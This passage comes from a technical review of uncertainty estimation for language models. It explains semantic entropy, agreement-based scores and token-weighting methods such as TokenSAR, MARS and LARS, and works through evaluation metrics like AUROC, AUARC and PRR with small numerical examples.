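Entailment has to hold in both directions because a one-way test would merge answers of different precision. "He was born in Paris" entails "He was born in France", but the reverse does not hold.

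Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two sets of answers to "What is the capital of France?"

| Probability | Three meanings | Two meanings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Paris | Paris |
| 0.4 | Rome | It's Paris |
| 0.1 | London | London |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Group totals | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Ordinary entropy is the same in both cases. Semantic entropy falls to −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.33 in the right-hand case, reflecting how little the model's answers disagree.

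With real samples, the result also depends on how one estimates the entropy. Kuhn and colleagues' formula averages −log *p*(*c* | *x*) over the groups with equal weight, which would yield 1.20 for the right-hand column. Farquhar and colleagues instead scale the group totals to sum to 1 and weight each group by its scaled total, which yields 0.33. They also propose a discrete version, for models whose probabilities are unavailable, that uses the share of samples in each group. For example, seven answers meaning Paris and three meaning London give −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3) = 0.61.

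Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open models from Meta. With the 30-billion-parameter version and ten samples per question, the method had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Just counting the groups gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model produced 1.9 distinct meanings on average when it answered correctly and 3.9 when it answered wrongly. They also checked the grouping by hand on 300 generated answers and found it accurate 93% of the time on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA.

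Farquhar and colleagues extended the tests to full-sentence answers, with 30 combinations of task and model. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, and 0.691 for entropy over wordings. The gap suggests that much of the entropy over wordings was irrelevant to correctness, although that entropy was computed from length-normalized probabilities. Semantic entropy does not always improve on a good score from a single answer. In the experiments by Aichberger and colleagues, the likelihood of a single greedy answer, without length normalization, did slightly better on average than the best version of semantic entropy.

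Some of the method's weaknesses come from how it groups answers. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The answers agree, but the exact date is more specific than the year, so the method separated them and reported high uncertainty. Irrelevant details cause the same problem. "He and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon" entails "He landed on the Moon", but not the other way around. Kuhn and colleagues also acknowledge that the method still gives too much weight to tokens other than keywords, since each group total is a sum of ordinary sequence probabilities. Lin and colleagues tested one possible remedy, replacing these probabilities with CSL scores.

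Semantic entropy also measures uncertainty across all the possible answers, not confidence in one of them, so in the right-hand column above it is 0.33 whether the system replies "Paris" or "London". The group totals, 0.9 and 0.1, do distinguish the two replies. Neither quantity reveals an error that the model makes consistently, for example because it learned a common misconception. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not detect such errors.

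### Deg: agreement with the other samples

*Generating with Confidence* proposes a score for individual answers that needs no token probabilities. The score, Deg, is an answer's average similarity to all the sampled answers. For $m$ samples,

$$C_{\mathrm{Deg}}(x, s_j) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_{jk}$$

where $w_{jk}$ is the similarity between answers $j$ and $k$ on a scale from 0 to 1. In the version that worked best, a model for recognizing entailment estimates the probability that one answer entails the other, and $w_{jk}$ is the average over the two directions. The name comes from graph theory: if answers are points and similarities are the strengths of the links between them, the sum of a point's links is its degree.

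Suppose a model gives four answers to the question about the French capital, with these invented similarities:

| | Paris | It's Paris | Paris, France | London | Deg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| It's Paris | 0.95 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Paris, France | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| London | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 |

The three correct answers agree with one another, and "London" gets a low score. The corresponding uncertainty for the question is one minus the average of the last column, or about 0.39.

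For LLaMA on TriviaQA, keeping only the half of the questions with the lowest uncertainty by this measure raised accuracy from 62% to about 90%. Three samples were enough to get much of the benefit. Deg fails with greedy decoding, which makes all the samples identical. Like semantic entropy, it cannot detect a mistake that the model repeats every time. It also gives low confidence scores to valid answers when a question has several of them, because answers such as "2017" and "2018" do not support each other.

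Researchers disagree about whether to use graded similarities or firm groups. *Generating with Confidence* argues that two answers often can't be classed simply as having the same meaning or different meanings. For example, a model asked which city Zeus was the patron god of might say "Olympia" or "Greece", which are neither equivalent nor unrelated. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, argues that average distances count differences in wording as disagreement. It recommends grouping equivalent answers first and measuring distances only between groups. The table above shows the effect of wording on a small scale. The three Paris answers mean the same thing but have different scores, all below the 0.75 each would get if the comparison ignored wording and gave "London" zero similarity.

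### Does the comparison measure the right thing?

Both approaches depend on the model that compares answers. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that this component limits the whole family of methods. In their view, two answers should count as the same if they give the same fact in reply to the question, and standard comparison models measure something else. They tested this on sets of 1,000 answer pairs:

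- A general-purpose text encoder, which turns text into lists of numbers that can be compared, gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that differed in the key fact.
- The internal representations of a language model gave 0.87 to contradictory sentences with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital".
- Entailment models gave only 0.29 to correct answers of very different lengths.

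Their alternative is an encoder that reads the question together with one answer. To train it, they sampled answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had another model mark them right or wrong. Two correct answers to the same question formed a matching pair, and a correct and an incorrect answer formed a mismatched pair. Training pushed the similarity of matching pairs above that of mismatched pairs by at least 0.2.

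They then put this encoder into existing methods without changing anything else. The table gives the mean AUROC over 18 combinations of model and dataset, half of which use questions about images.

| Method | Standard comparison | New encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Kernel language entropy, which uses graded similarities (better version) | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| COS, based on the eigenvalues of the similarity table (better version) | 0.679 | 0.759 |

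Across seven methods, AUROC improved in 120 of 126 comparisons. The encoder also cut the time for comparing answers from over a second per question to 0.03 or 0.04 seconds, because it processes each answer once rather than each pair of answers. These times exclude generating the 20 samples.

The gains are large, but part of them may reflect a weak starting point. On TriviaQA, the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.577 to 0.840, but Kuhn and colleagues had already reported 0.83 with a standard entailment model. The two studies differ in language models, sampling settings and grading, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that standard comparisons work well in some settings. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 to judge entailment because it agreed well with human raters, and the table does not show how much the new encoder would add to such a judge.

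The training rule also assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. For "Name a moon of Jupiter", it would teach the encoder that Io and Europa are equivalent. That might help to predict correctness, but the encoder would no longer test whether two answers state the same fact. Leaving out the question lowered the AUROC of COS in all 18 combinations, but the mean fell only from 0.759 to 0.742, a smaller drop than the argument implies.

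Hoche and colleagues report that the encoder also groups identical false answers together. The encoder is meant to detect agreement, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times will still appear certain.

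## Measuring a confidence score with AUROC and AUARC

Sequence likelihood is a negative number with no lower limit, Deg lies between 0 and 1, and semantic entropy rises as the model becomes less certain. AUROC and AUARC can compare scores on different scales because they use only how a score ranks the answers and whether each answer is labeled right or wrong. Errors in the labels distort both metrics, as a later section describes.

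Six answers are enough to compute both measures by hand. Suppose a model answers six questions and its sequence likelihood ranks the answers as follows:

| Position | Sequence likelihood | Probability | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.74 | Yes |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.61 | No |
| 4 | −0.9 | 0.41 | Yes |
| 5 | −1.6 | 0.20 | No |
| 6 | −2.4 | 0.09 | No |

The only flaw in this ranking is that a wrong answer is in position 3, just above a right one.

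### AUROC

AUROC is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. It equals the fraction of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher. Here, three right and three wrong answers form nine pairs. The right answers in positions 1 and 2 score higher than all three wrong answers, and the right answer in position 4 scores higher than two. That makes 8 pairs out of 9, so the AUROC is 0.889.

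If $C_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and there are $n_R$ right and $n_W$ wrong answers, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} \Bigl(\mathbf{1}[C_i > C_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[C_i = C_j]\Bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, a random one 0.5 on average, and a completely reversed one 0. The value is not an accuracy: in the example it is 0.889, although only half the answers are right.

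AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) notes that this area equals the proportion of correctly ordered pairs. As a threshold drops past one answer at a time, the curve plots the share of right answers above it on the vertical axis and the share of wrong answers above it on the horizontal axis. In the example, each right answer moves the curve up by 1/3 and each wrong answer moves it right by 1/3. The area under the curve is made up of three columns, each 1/3 wide, with heights of 2/3, 1 and 1, for a total area of 8/9. Each column belongs to one wrong answer, and its height is the share of right answers ranked above that answer, so the total area is the proportion of pairs in the correct order.

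### AUARC

AUARC is closer than AUROC to what an operator does when a system answers selectively. To compute it, we reject answers one at a time, from least to most confident, and record the accuracy of the remaining answers at each step. AUARC is the average of these accuracies.

| Answers kept | Accuracy in the example | Accuracy with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
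| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average (AUARC) | 0.753 | 0.808 |

Let $a_{(1)}, \dots, a_{(N)}$ be the labels, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, from the most to the least confident answer. Then

$$A_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_{(i)}, \qquad \mathrm{AUARC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} A_k$$

A random ranking has an expected AUARC equal to the base accuracy, here 0.50, because it keeps a random subset of answers at every step, and a random subset has the same expected accuracy as the whole set. Even a perfect ranking has an AUARC below 1, because the average includes the early steps, when some wrong answers still remain.

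The underlying graph, which plots accuracy against the share of answers rejected, comes from *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2009). Nadeem and colleagues studied programs that diagnose cancer from gene activity, where it can be safer to give no diagnosis than an unreliable one. They credit the idea of rejecting doubtful cases to C. K. Chow's work of 1957. Chow later showed that the error rate never rises as more cases are rejected, but his optimal trade-off requires exact probabilities for each class. With real scores, rejecting more answers can lower accuracy. In the example, rejecting the right answer in position 4 lowers it from 0.75 to 0.67.

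Nadeem and colleagues compared the curves directly and suggested measuring the area under them as future work. This area is now a common measure. For example, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) reports it alongside AUROC for models that answer questions about text and images.

Nadeem and colleagues also end every curve at an accuracy of 1 when the system rejects everything, although no answers remain. The formula above omits that point. Including it and joining the points with straight lines would give 0.794 in the example instead of 0.753. The difference is $(1-a)/2N$ for base accuracy $a$, so with 1,000 answers it is at most 0.0005.

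Other papers plot errors instead of accuracy. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines coverage as the share of cases the system accepts, and selective risk as the average loss on those cases, which is typically their error rate. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, averages this risk over every possible number of accepted cases and calls the result AURC. Lower values are better. AURC equals one minus AUARC, which is 0.247 for the six answers.

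### How much each position counts

The two measures penalize mistakes in the ranking differently. AUROC loses the same amount, $1/(n_R n_W)$, for every pair in the wrong order, wherever the two answers are in the ranking. In AUARC, an answer near the top counts more because it remains in the kept set for longer. The label in position $i$ has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=i}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$$

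For six answers, the weights from top to bottom are 0.408, 0.242, 0.158, 0.103, 0.061 and 0.028. The right answers are in positions 1, 2 and 4, and their weights again add up to 0.753. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) likewise describes the error version as a risk in which each case's weight depends on its confidence score.

If a wrong answer is ranked directly above a right one, in positions $i$ and $i+1$, swapping them raises AUARC by $1/(N i)$. At positions 3 and 4 of the example, the swap adds 1/18, or 0.056, and makes the ranking perfect. A swap at positions 1 and 2 would add 0.167. With thousands of answers, each answer in the most confident 1% has more than 4.6 times the average weight, while the answer in the middle of the ranking has about 0.7 times the average. One confident mistake can therefore noticeably lower AUARC in a small test.

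### The effect of base accuracy

AUROC depends on how the scores of right answers compare with those of wrong answers, but not on how many of each there are. Suppose the test includes a second copy of every wrong answer, with the same score. Base accuracy falls from 50% to 33%. AUROC is still 0.889, because 16 of the 18 pairs are now in the right order. But AUARC falls from 0.753 to 0.600, even though the score separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

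Duplicating every wrong answer leaves AUROC unchanged. If the extra wrong answers are new ones with scores from the same distribution, AUROC stays the same only on average, and it varies more between samples when there are few right answers or few wrong ones. Harder questions may also change the score distributions, for example by making the model less confident in its right answers, and then AUROC can change.

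With many answers, the highest possible AUARC follows from the base accuracy $a$ alone. A perfect ranking has an accuracy of 1 as long as the system keeps a share $c$ of at most $a$. Beyond that point it has to keep wrong answers too, and accuracy is $a/c$. The area is

$$\int_0^a 1\,dc + \int_a^1 \frac{a}{c}\,dc = a\,(1 - \ln a)$$

In the tests by Lin and colleagues, Gemma-7B answered 47.2% of the Natural Questions and 92.6% of the CoQA questions correctly. The formula gives upper limits on AUARC of 0.826 for Natural Questions and 0.997 for CoQA, which match the values they report. A random ranking on CoQA has an expected AUARC of 0.926, which is higher than that of a perfect ranking on Natural Questions. The same is true of the other two models they tested.

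The problem also arises when different models answer the same questions. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) gives the example of an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. An ensemble usually makes fewer errors than a single model, so its risk–coverage curve can be lower even if its confidence score is no better at detecting errors. Raw AUARC values are therefore comparable only between confidence scores for the same answers.

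### The prediction rejection ratio

To compare results across datasets, one can express AUARC as a share of the possible improvement over a random ranking:

$$\frac{\mathrm{AUARC} - \mathrm{AUARC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUARC}_{\text{perfect}} - \mathrm{AUARC}_{\text{random}}} = \frac{0.753 - 0.500}{0.808 - 0.500} = 0.82$$

This is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) for answers that are either right or wrong. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024), which compares many scores with shared software, credits the measure to a 2017 paper by Andrey Malinin and colleagues. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) still uses it as the main measure.

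Rescaling removes most, but not all, of the effect of base accuracy. With the duplicated wrong answers, the random value is 0.333 and the perfect value is 0.665, so the ratio is 0.80 instead of 0.82.

PRR is negative when a ranking is worse than random, although *Unconditional Truthfulness* (2024) describes it as ranging from 0 to 1. For example, reversing a perfect ranking of the six answers gives −1. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, a score based on Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, had a PRR of −0.54 on outputs of 7 to 24 characters. The outputs with the lowest confidence tended to be the better ones.

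PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree, as in the translation tests described earlier. AUROC requires a cutoff above which an output counts as right, and the LM-Polygraph benchmark paper calls the cutoffs chosen in earlier work quite arbitrary. Suppose four translations have quality scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2, from most to least confident. With a cutoff of 0.7, one of the four pairs of a right and a wrong translation is in the wrong order, so AUROC is 0.75. With a cutoff of 0.5, only the last translation counts as wrong, and AUROC is 1. PRR, which needs no cutoff, is 0.84.

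Many recent papers compute PRR over only the first 50% of rejections. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026), which introduces RAUQ, does so because rejecting more than half of the outputs is typically impractical. *ReDAct* (2026) uses the same limit to keep excessive rejection from artificially inflating quality.

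The limit can change PRR considerably, so a PRR over half the rejections is not comparable with one over all of them. For the six answers, only the steps at which the system keeps 6, 5, 4 or 3 of them count. The average accuracy over these steps is 0.629 for the example and 0.713 for a perfect ranking, so PRR falls from 0.82 to 0.61. The order within the most confident half also stops mattering, because the system keeps all of those answers at every step.

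### Two scores with the same AUROC

A single number for a whole curve can hide the part that matters to a particular user. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and two confidence scores rank the answers differently:

- Score U puts 48 right answers at the top. The other 52 answers, 32 right and 20 wrong, follow in random order.
- Score V puts 12 wrong answers at the bottom. The other 88 answers, 80 right and 8 wrong, are above them in random order.

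Score U identifies answers that are almost certainly right, and score V those that are almost certainly wrong. The table gives expected values over the random orders.

| | Score U | Score V |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy with no rejections | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy after rejecting 12 answers | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| Accuracy after rejecting 52 answers | 100% | 90.9% |
| AUARC | 0.935 | 0.902 |
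| PRR, all rejections | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| PRR, first 50% of rejections | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Score V is better for a user who can reject only a few answers. If a help desk has staff to check 12 of the 100 answers, it will send out 8 wrong answers with score V and about 15 with score U. AUROC does not show this difference, and AUARC is higher for score U, the worse choice here, because it gives the most weight to the top of the ranking. Only the PRR over the first half of rejections is higher for score V. Score U is better for a user who can reject half the answers and needs the rest to be right, such as someone selecting answers for a reference work.

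Nadeem and colleagues call this pattern crossing curves. Across 90 experiments with artificial data, some of it modeled on real patients, they counted 43 cases of curves that crossed, 64 of curves that started together and then diverged, and 22 of curves that stayed about the same distance apart. In one experiment, a support vector machine was right in about 87% of cases and a random forest in 85% when neither rejected any. The random forest was more accurate when half the cases were rejected.

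They advise starting from what the user can accept. If the user knows what share of answers the system may reject, the best score is the one with the highest accuracy at that rate. If the user needs a certain accuracy, the best score is the one that reaches it with the fewest rejections. Published areas under a curve help with a first selection, but the final choice requires the curve itself.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) criticizes current summary measures and proposes another, AUGRC. It is the average risk of undetected failures, meaning errors that the system accepts, counted as a share of all cases, not just those kept. For the six answers, the numbers of wrong answers kept are 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and dividing their sum by 6 × 6 gives 0.194.

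An error at the very top then counts six times as much as one at the bottom, compared with almost fifteen times in AUARC. But for a fixed set of answers, AUGRC ranks scores exactly as AUROC does, because the sum of wrong answers kept depends only on the number of wrong answers and the number of pairs in the wrong order, and it grows by one for each such pair. AUGRC is 0.053 for both score U and score V, so the help desk cannot use it to choose between them.

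### Ties

Some scores give many answers the same value, for example when a model states its confidence in round percentages. AUROC counts a tied pair as half a correctly ordered pair. For AUARC, *ShiftGuard* averages the result over all possible orders within each tied group. If the answers in positions 3 and 4 of the example had equal scores, AUROC would be 8.5/9, or 0.944. AUARC would be 0.781, halfway between its values for the two possible orders.

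Software that leaves tied answers in the order of the data file can give a misleading AUARC. A score that gives all six answers the same value contains no information, so its AUARC should be 0.50. But if the file lists the right answers first, the software returns 0.808, the value for a perfect ranking.

Ties also lose information that a finer score would provide. Suppose the model's only scores are "yes" for the first four answers and "no" for the last two. AUROC falls from 0.889 to 0.833 and AUARC from 0.753 to 0.683. The operator also has fewer options, since a threshold can accept or reject the first four answers only as a group.

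### Changes of scale

AUROC, AUARC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores, including ties, so any strictly increasing change of scale leaves them unchanged. For example, exponentiating the sequence likelihoods in the first table gives the probabilities beside them, and both columns have an AUROC of 0.889 and an AUARC of 0.753. Reversing the order, such as by entering an uncertainty measure as if it were a confidence score, changes the AUROC from 0.889 to 0.111.

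Dividing by length can reorder the answers, as in the earlier examples, because each answer is divided by its own length. It is therefore not a change of scale in this sense.

Because of this invariance, neither measure can detect overconfidence. If the six scores were 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94, AUROC and AUARC would not change, even though only half the answers are right. Checking whether the scores match observed accuracy requires a calibration test, which a later section covers.

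Methods that convert scores into estimated accuracies do not always preserve the order of the scores. The LM-Polygraph benchmark paper describes one that sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the average quality of the labeled outputs in its bin. All answers in a bin then become tied, and two bins can swap order if the less confident one has the higher average. The paper also describes a method based on isotonic regression, which preserves the order by fitting an increasing curve.

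## Weighting tokens with an outside model

The mean log-probability counts every token equally, so "emerged" could push the correct World Cup answer below the wrong one. A weighted likelihood lets some tokens count for more than others:

$$C_w(x, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad w_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t = 1$$

Here $w_t$ is the weight of token $t$. With equal weights, $w_t = 1/T$, the formula gives the length-normalized likelihood. The formula does not cover the plain sum, which gives each token a weight of 1, so that the weights add up to $T$. Some papers use the exponential of the score, which is the product of the token probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. Taking the exponential does not change how texts are ranked.

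Requiring the weights to sum to 1 keeps the number of tokens from driving the score. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) notes that UQAC multiplies the probabilities of selected tokens without this requirement, so its score also depends on how many tokens it selects. But a weighted average, like the mean, discards answer length, which was a valuable signal for long mathematical solutions.

Suppose the country in each World Cup answer gets a weight of 0.8 and each of the other two tokens gets 0.1:

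| | Answer A (correct) | Answer B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Argentina emerged victorious" | "France won it" |
| Contribution of the country | −0.084 | −0.733 |
| Contribution of the other tokens | −0.183 | −0.021 |
| Weighted score | −0.27 | −0.75 |
| Mean log-probability | −0.65 | −0.38 |

The correct answer now ranks first. With these probabilities, it does so whenever the country has more than half the weight, so the weights do not have to be precise. Finding the key word automatically is difficult, and several methods use a second, smaller model to do it.

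### TokenSAR: removing one token at a time

Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, treat a token as relevant if the meaning of the answer changes without it. Their score, TokenSAR, takes three steps:

1. Remove one token from the answer. A similarity model compares the shortened answer with the full one, each together with the question, and returns a number $g$ from 0 to 1. Repeat this for every token.
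2. Take $1 - g$ as the relevance of the token.
3. Divide each relevance by the total, so that the weights sum to 1, and add up the weighted log-probabilities.

The similarity model is a version of RoBERTa-large, an older type of language model that processes text but does not generate it. TokenSAR is the negative of the weighted sum, so higher values mean more uncertainty.

One of their examples is the question "What is the ratio of the mass of an object to its volume?" with the answer "density of an object". The numbers in this table are invented:

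| Token | Similarity without it | Relevance | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| density | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| of | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| an | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.8 |
| object | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

The mean log-probability is −0.51, and "of" accounts for 79% of it. The weighted score is −0.20, and "of" accounts for half of it despite a weight of only 0.06, because its probability is much lower than the other tokens'.

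To show that such tokens matter in practice, Duan and colleagues measured relevance in CoQA answers from OPT-13B. Most tokens had low relevance, and together they contributed more of the total uncertainty than the relevant ones. These totals are sums over each group, and the irrelevant group was much larger, so a typical irrelevant token is not necessarily more uncertain than a relevant one.

They also propose a score for several sampled answers. SentSAR raises the probability of each answer $s_j$ according to its similarity to the others:

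$$E(s_j) = -\log\Bigl(p(s_j \mid x) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k \ne j} g(s_j, s_k)\, p(s_k \mid x)\Bigr)$$

The uncertainty for the question is the average of $E$ over the samples. In the experiments, $t$ is 0.001. This multiplies the support from other answers by 1,000, so an answer's own probability hardly matters unless the others are very different from it or very improbable. The full method, SAR, uses the same formula but replaces each probability with $e^{-\mathrm{TokenSAR}}$.

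Duan and colleagues tested these scores on two groups of models, sampling five or ten answers per question. They counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference, measured by Rouge-L, passed a threshold. The table gives average AUROC.

| Score | Instruction-trained models, TriviaQA and SciQ (science questions) | Other models, CoQA and TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, not length-normalized | 0.675 | 0.643 |
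| Entropy, length-normalized | 0.644 | 0.712 |
| TokenSAR | 0.678 | 0.715 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.653 | 0.731 |
| SentSAR | 0.727 | 0.696 |
| SAR | 0.724 | 0.742 |

In each column, TokenSAR is only 0.003 above the better of the two unweighted entropies. For the instruction-trained models, SAR's gain comes almost entirely from comparing answers, and adding token weights to SentSAR slightly lowers the average. These figures are little evidence of how well TokenSAR scores a single answer, which later experiments tested separately.

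### MARS: weighting whole phrases

Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024) object in *MARS* that TokenSAR weights the pieces of a name separately. They asked for the tallest building in the world and scored a long answer that begins with "The Burj Khalifa in Dubai" and ends by praising "modern engineering and architecture". The tokenizer splits the name into "Bur", "j", "K", "hal" and "ifa". Removing any one piece leaves the name recognizable, so each gets a weight between 0.02 and 0.03, about the same as "the" or a comma. "Engineering" gets the highest weight, 0.07.

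The MARS paper also objects to the amount of computation TokenSAR requires. TokenSAR runs a model with about 355 million parameters once for each token, while MARS runs one with 110 million parameters once for the whole answer. The paper estimates that TokenSAR needs 30 times as much computation for a ten-token answer.

MARS determines the importance of each part of an answer as follows:

1. Divide the answer into phrases, such as "William Shakespeare" or "is written".
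2. Remove one phrase. A model trained to grade answers compares what is left with the full answer, as if the full answer were the reference, and estimates the probability $o$ that the shortened answer is correct.
3. Divide $1 - o$ equally among the tokens of the phrase.
4. Apply a softmax with a temperature of 0.01, which gives each token an importance $u_t$. The importances sum to 1.
5. Average the importance with the uniform weight: $w_t = \frac{1}{2T} + \frac{u_t}{2}$.

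The low temperature sharply concentrates the importance. A token whose value in step 3 is 0.05 higher than another's gets $e^5$ (about 150) times as much. The uniform half in step 5 limits the effect of giving importance to the wrong tokens. To save time, Bakman and colleagues trained the 110-million-parameter model to predict both the phrases and their importance directly.

When "It is Mars" answers a question about the Red Planet, this model gives "Mars" an importance of 0.956. If each word is one token, its weight is 1/6 + 0.478, or 0.64. A weight that large on the country would put the World Cup answers in the right order. A wrong planet could get just as much importance, because the grading model identifies the words that answer the question without a reference answer to check them against.

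The 2024 experiments covered five models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether answers were correct. For the likelihood of a single answer, MARS improved on the mean log-probability in all 15 combinations of model and question set. Average AUROC rose from 0.700 to 0.748 on TriviaQA, from 0.673 to 0.696 on Natural Questions and from 0.647 to 0.660 on WebQA. For the two models tested with both versions, about half of the gain on TriviaQA came from weighting phrases instead of single tokens. On 415 medical questions, where answers often run to several sentences, AUROC rose only from 0.624 to 0.629.

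### LARS: learning the whole score

A weighted sum uses a word's probability but ignores its meaning. *Do Not Design, Learn* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer that the tallest building "might be Burj Khalifa". If the model gives "might" a high probability, the word raises the score even though it expresses doubt.

They also found that Llama2-7B-chat gave higher probabilities to dates than to names of people on TriviaQA, although it answered both kinds of question about equally well. Any weighted sum of these probabilities would tend to favor answers that are dates.

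Their method, LARS, replaces the weighted sum with a trained scorer:

1. Sample six answers to each training question, including the most likely one, and have GPT-3.5 label the distinct answers right or wrong.
2. Give a RoBERTa model with 125 million parameters the question, followed by each answer token and its probability. The probability enters as a vector that stands for one of several ranges between 0 and 1.
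3. Train the model to output a number that predicts the label.

This lets the scorer treat a probability of 0.8 differently for a date, a surname and the word "might". The text and the probabilities both improve the AUROC. For Llama2-7B-chat on TriviaQA, LARS had an AUROC of 0.851, compared with 0.750 for a version trained on the text alone and 0.721 for one trained on the probabilities alone.

The text-only scorer uses no probabilities, yet its result is almost the same as the 0.751 that MARS gets for this model. It can only have learned which kinds of questions and answers tend to be wrong. Part of the advantage of LARS over weighted sums therefore comes from the labels, and what LARS learns from one set of questions may not apply to another.

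### How the scores compare

Yaldiz and colleagues compared all three methods on single answers from five instruction-trained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC over the models.

| Score | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.690 | 0.660 | 0.632 | 0.599 |
| MARS | 0.715 | 0.668 | 0.633 | 0.590 |
| TokenSAR | 0.740 | 0.684 | 0.646 | 0.626 |
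| LARS, trained on the same kind of questions | 0.846 | 0.788 | not tested | 0.742 |
| LARS, trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions | not tested | not tested | 0.703 | 0.626 |

TokenSAR does better here than in its original tests, and on average it beats MARS on all four datasets, despite the objections about broken names. With Llama2-13B-chat, MARS does worse than the mean log-probability on every dataset. The comparison omits the plain sum of log-probabilities for single answers, although the sum often did better than the mean in the tests described earlier.

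Token weights also matter less when a method compares several answers. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.798 with mean log-probabilities, 0.797 with MARS and 0.801 with TokenSAR. LARS raised it to 0.851, but LARS on a single answer scored 0.846.

LARS produces by far the largest gains, but they depend on suitable labels. Yaldiz and colleagues report that 1,000 labeled questions were enough for LARS to beat the best of the other scoring functions on TriviaQA. When its training data included no arithmetic, LARS only matched TokenSAR on GSM8K on average. They write that it still beat the other scoring functions for every model except Llama 3, but in their single-answer results it also scored slightly below TokenSAR for Gemma-7B and Llama2-13B.

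LARS is also harder to interpret. With a weighted sum, an operator can see how much each token lowered the score and check whether the drop comes from a name or a filler word. LARS doesn't provide this breakdown, which Yaldiz and colleagues list as a limitation, along with the maximum length of text that RoBERTa can read.

A score can rank answers well and still have a threshold that fails on new questions. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, set thresholds to catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured the gap between the target and the share actually caught, averaged over all targets. When they set the thresholds on TriviaQA and tested them on other TriviaQA questions, the average gap was at most 0.05 for both MARS and LARS. When they set the thresholds on GSM8K and tested them on TriviaQA questions answered by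 GPT-4o-mini, the average gap was 0.04 for MARS and 0.29 for LARS. With a gap as large as the one for LARS, a threshold meant to catch 60% of wrong answers could easily catch 30% or 90%.

In the same experiments, a prompt that encouraged confident answers made many scores less accurate. With GPT-4o-mini, the scores based on token probabilities lost the most accuracy.

SAR did poorly on mathematics in later tests by Zhang and colleagues. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, its AUROC was 0.503 on GSM8K, 0.446 on MATH500 and 0.431 on DeepScaleR, all near or below chance. The plain sum of log-probabilities did far better on all three. SAR normalizes its token weights, so it cannot use the length of a solution. It also depends on a general-purpose similarity model, which may miss a wrong number in a long calculation.

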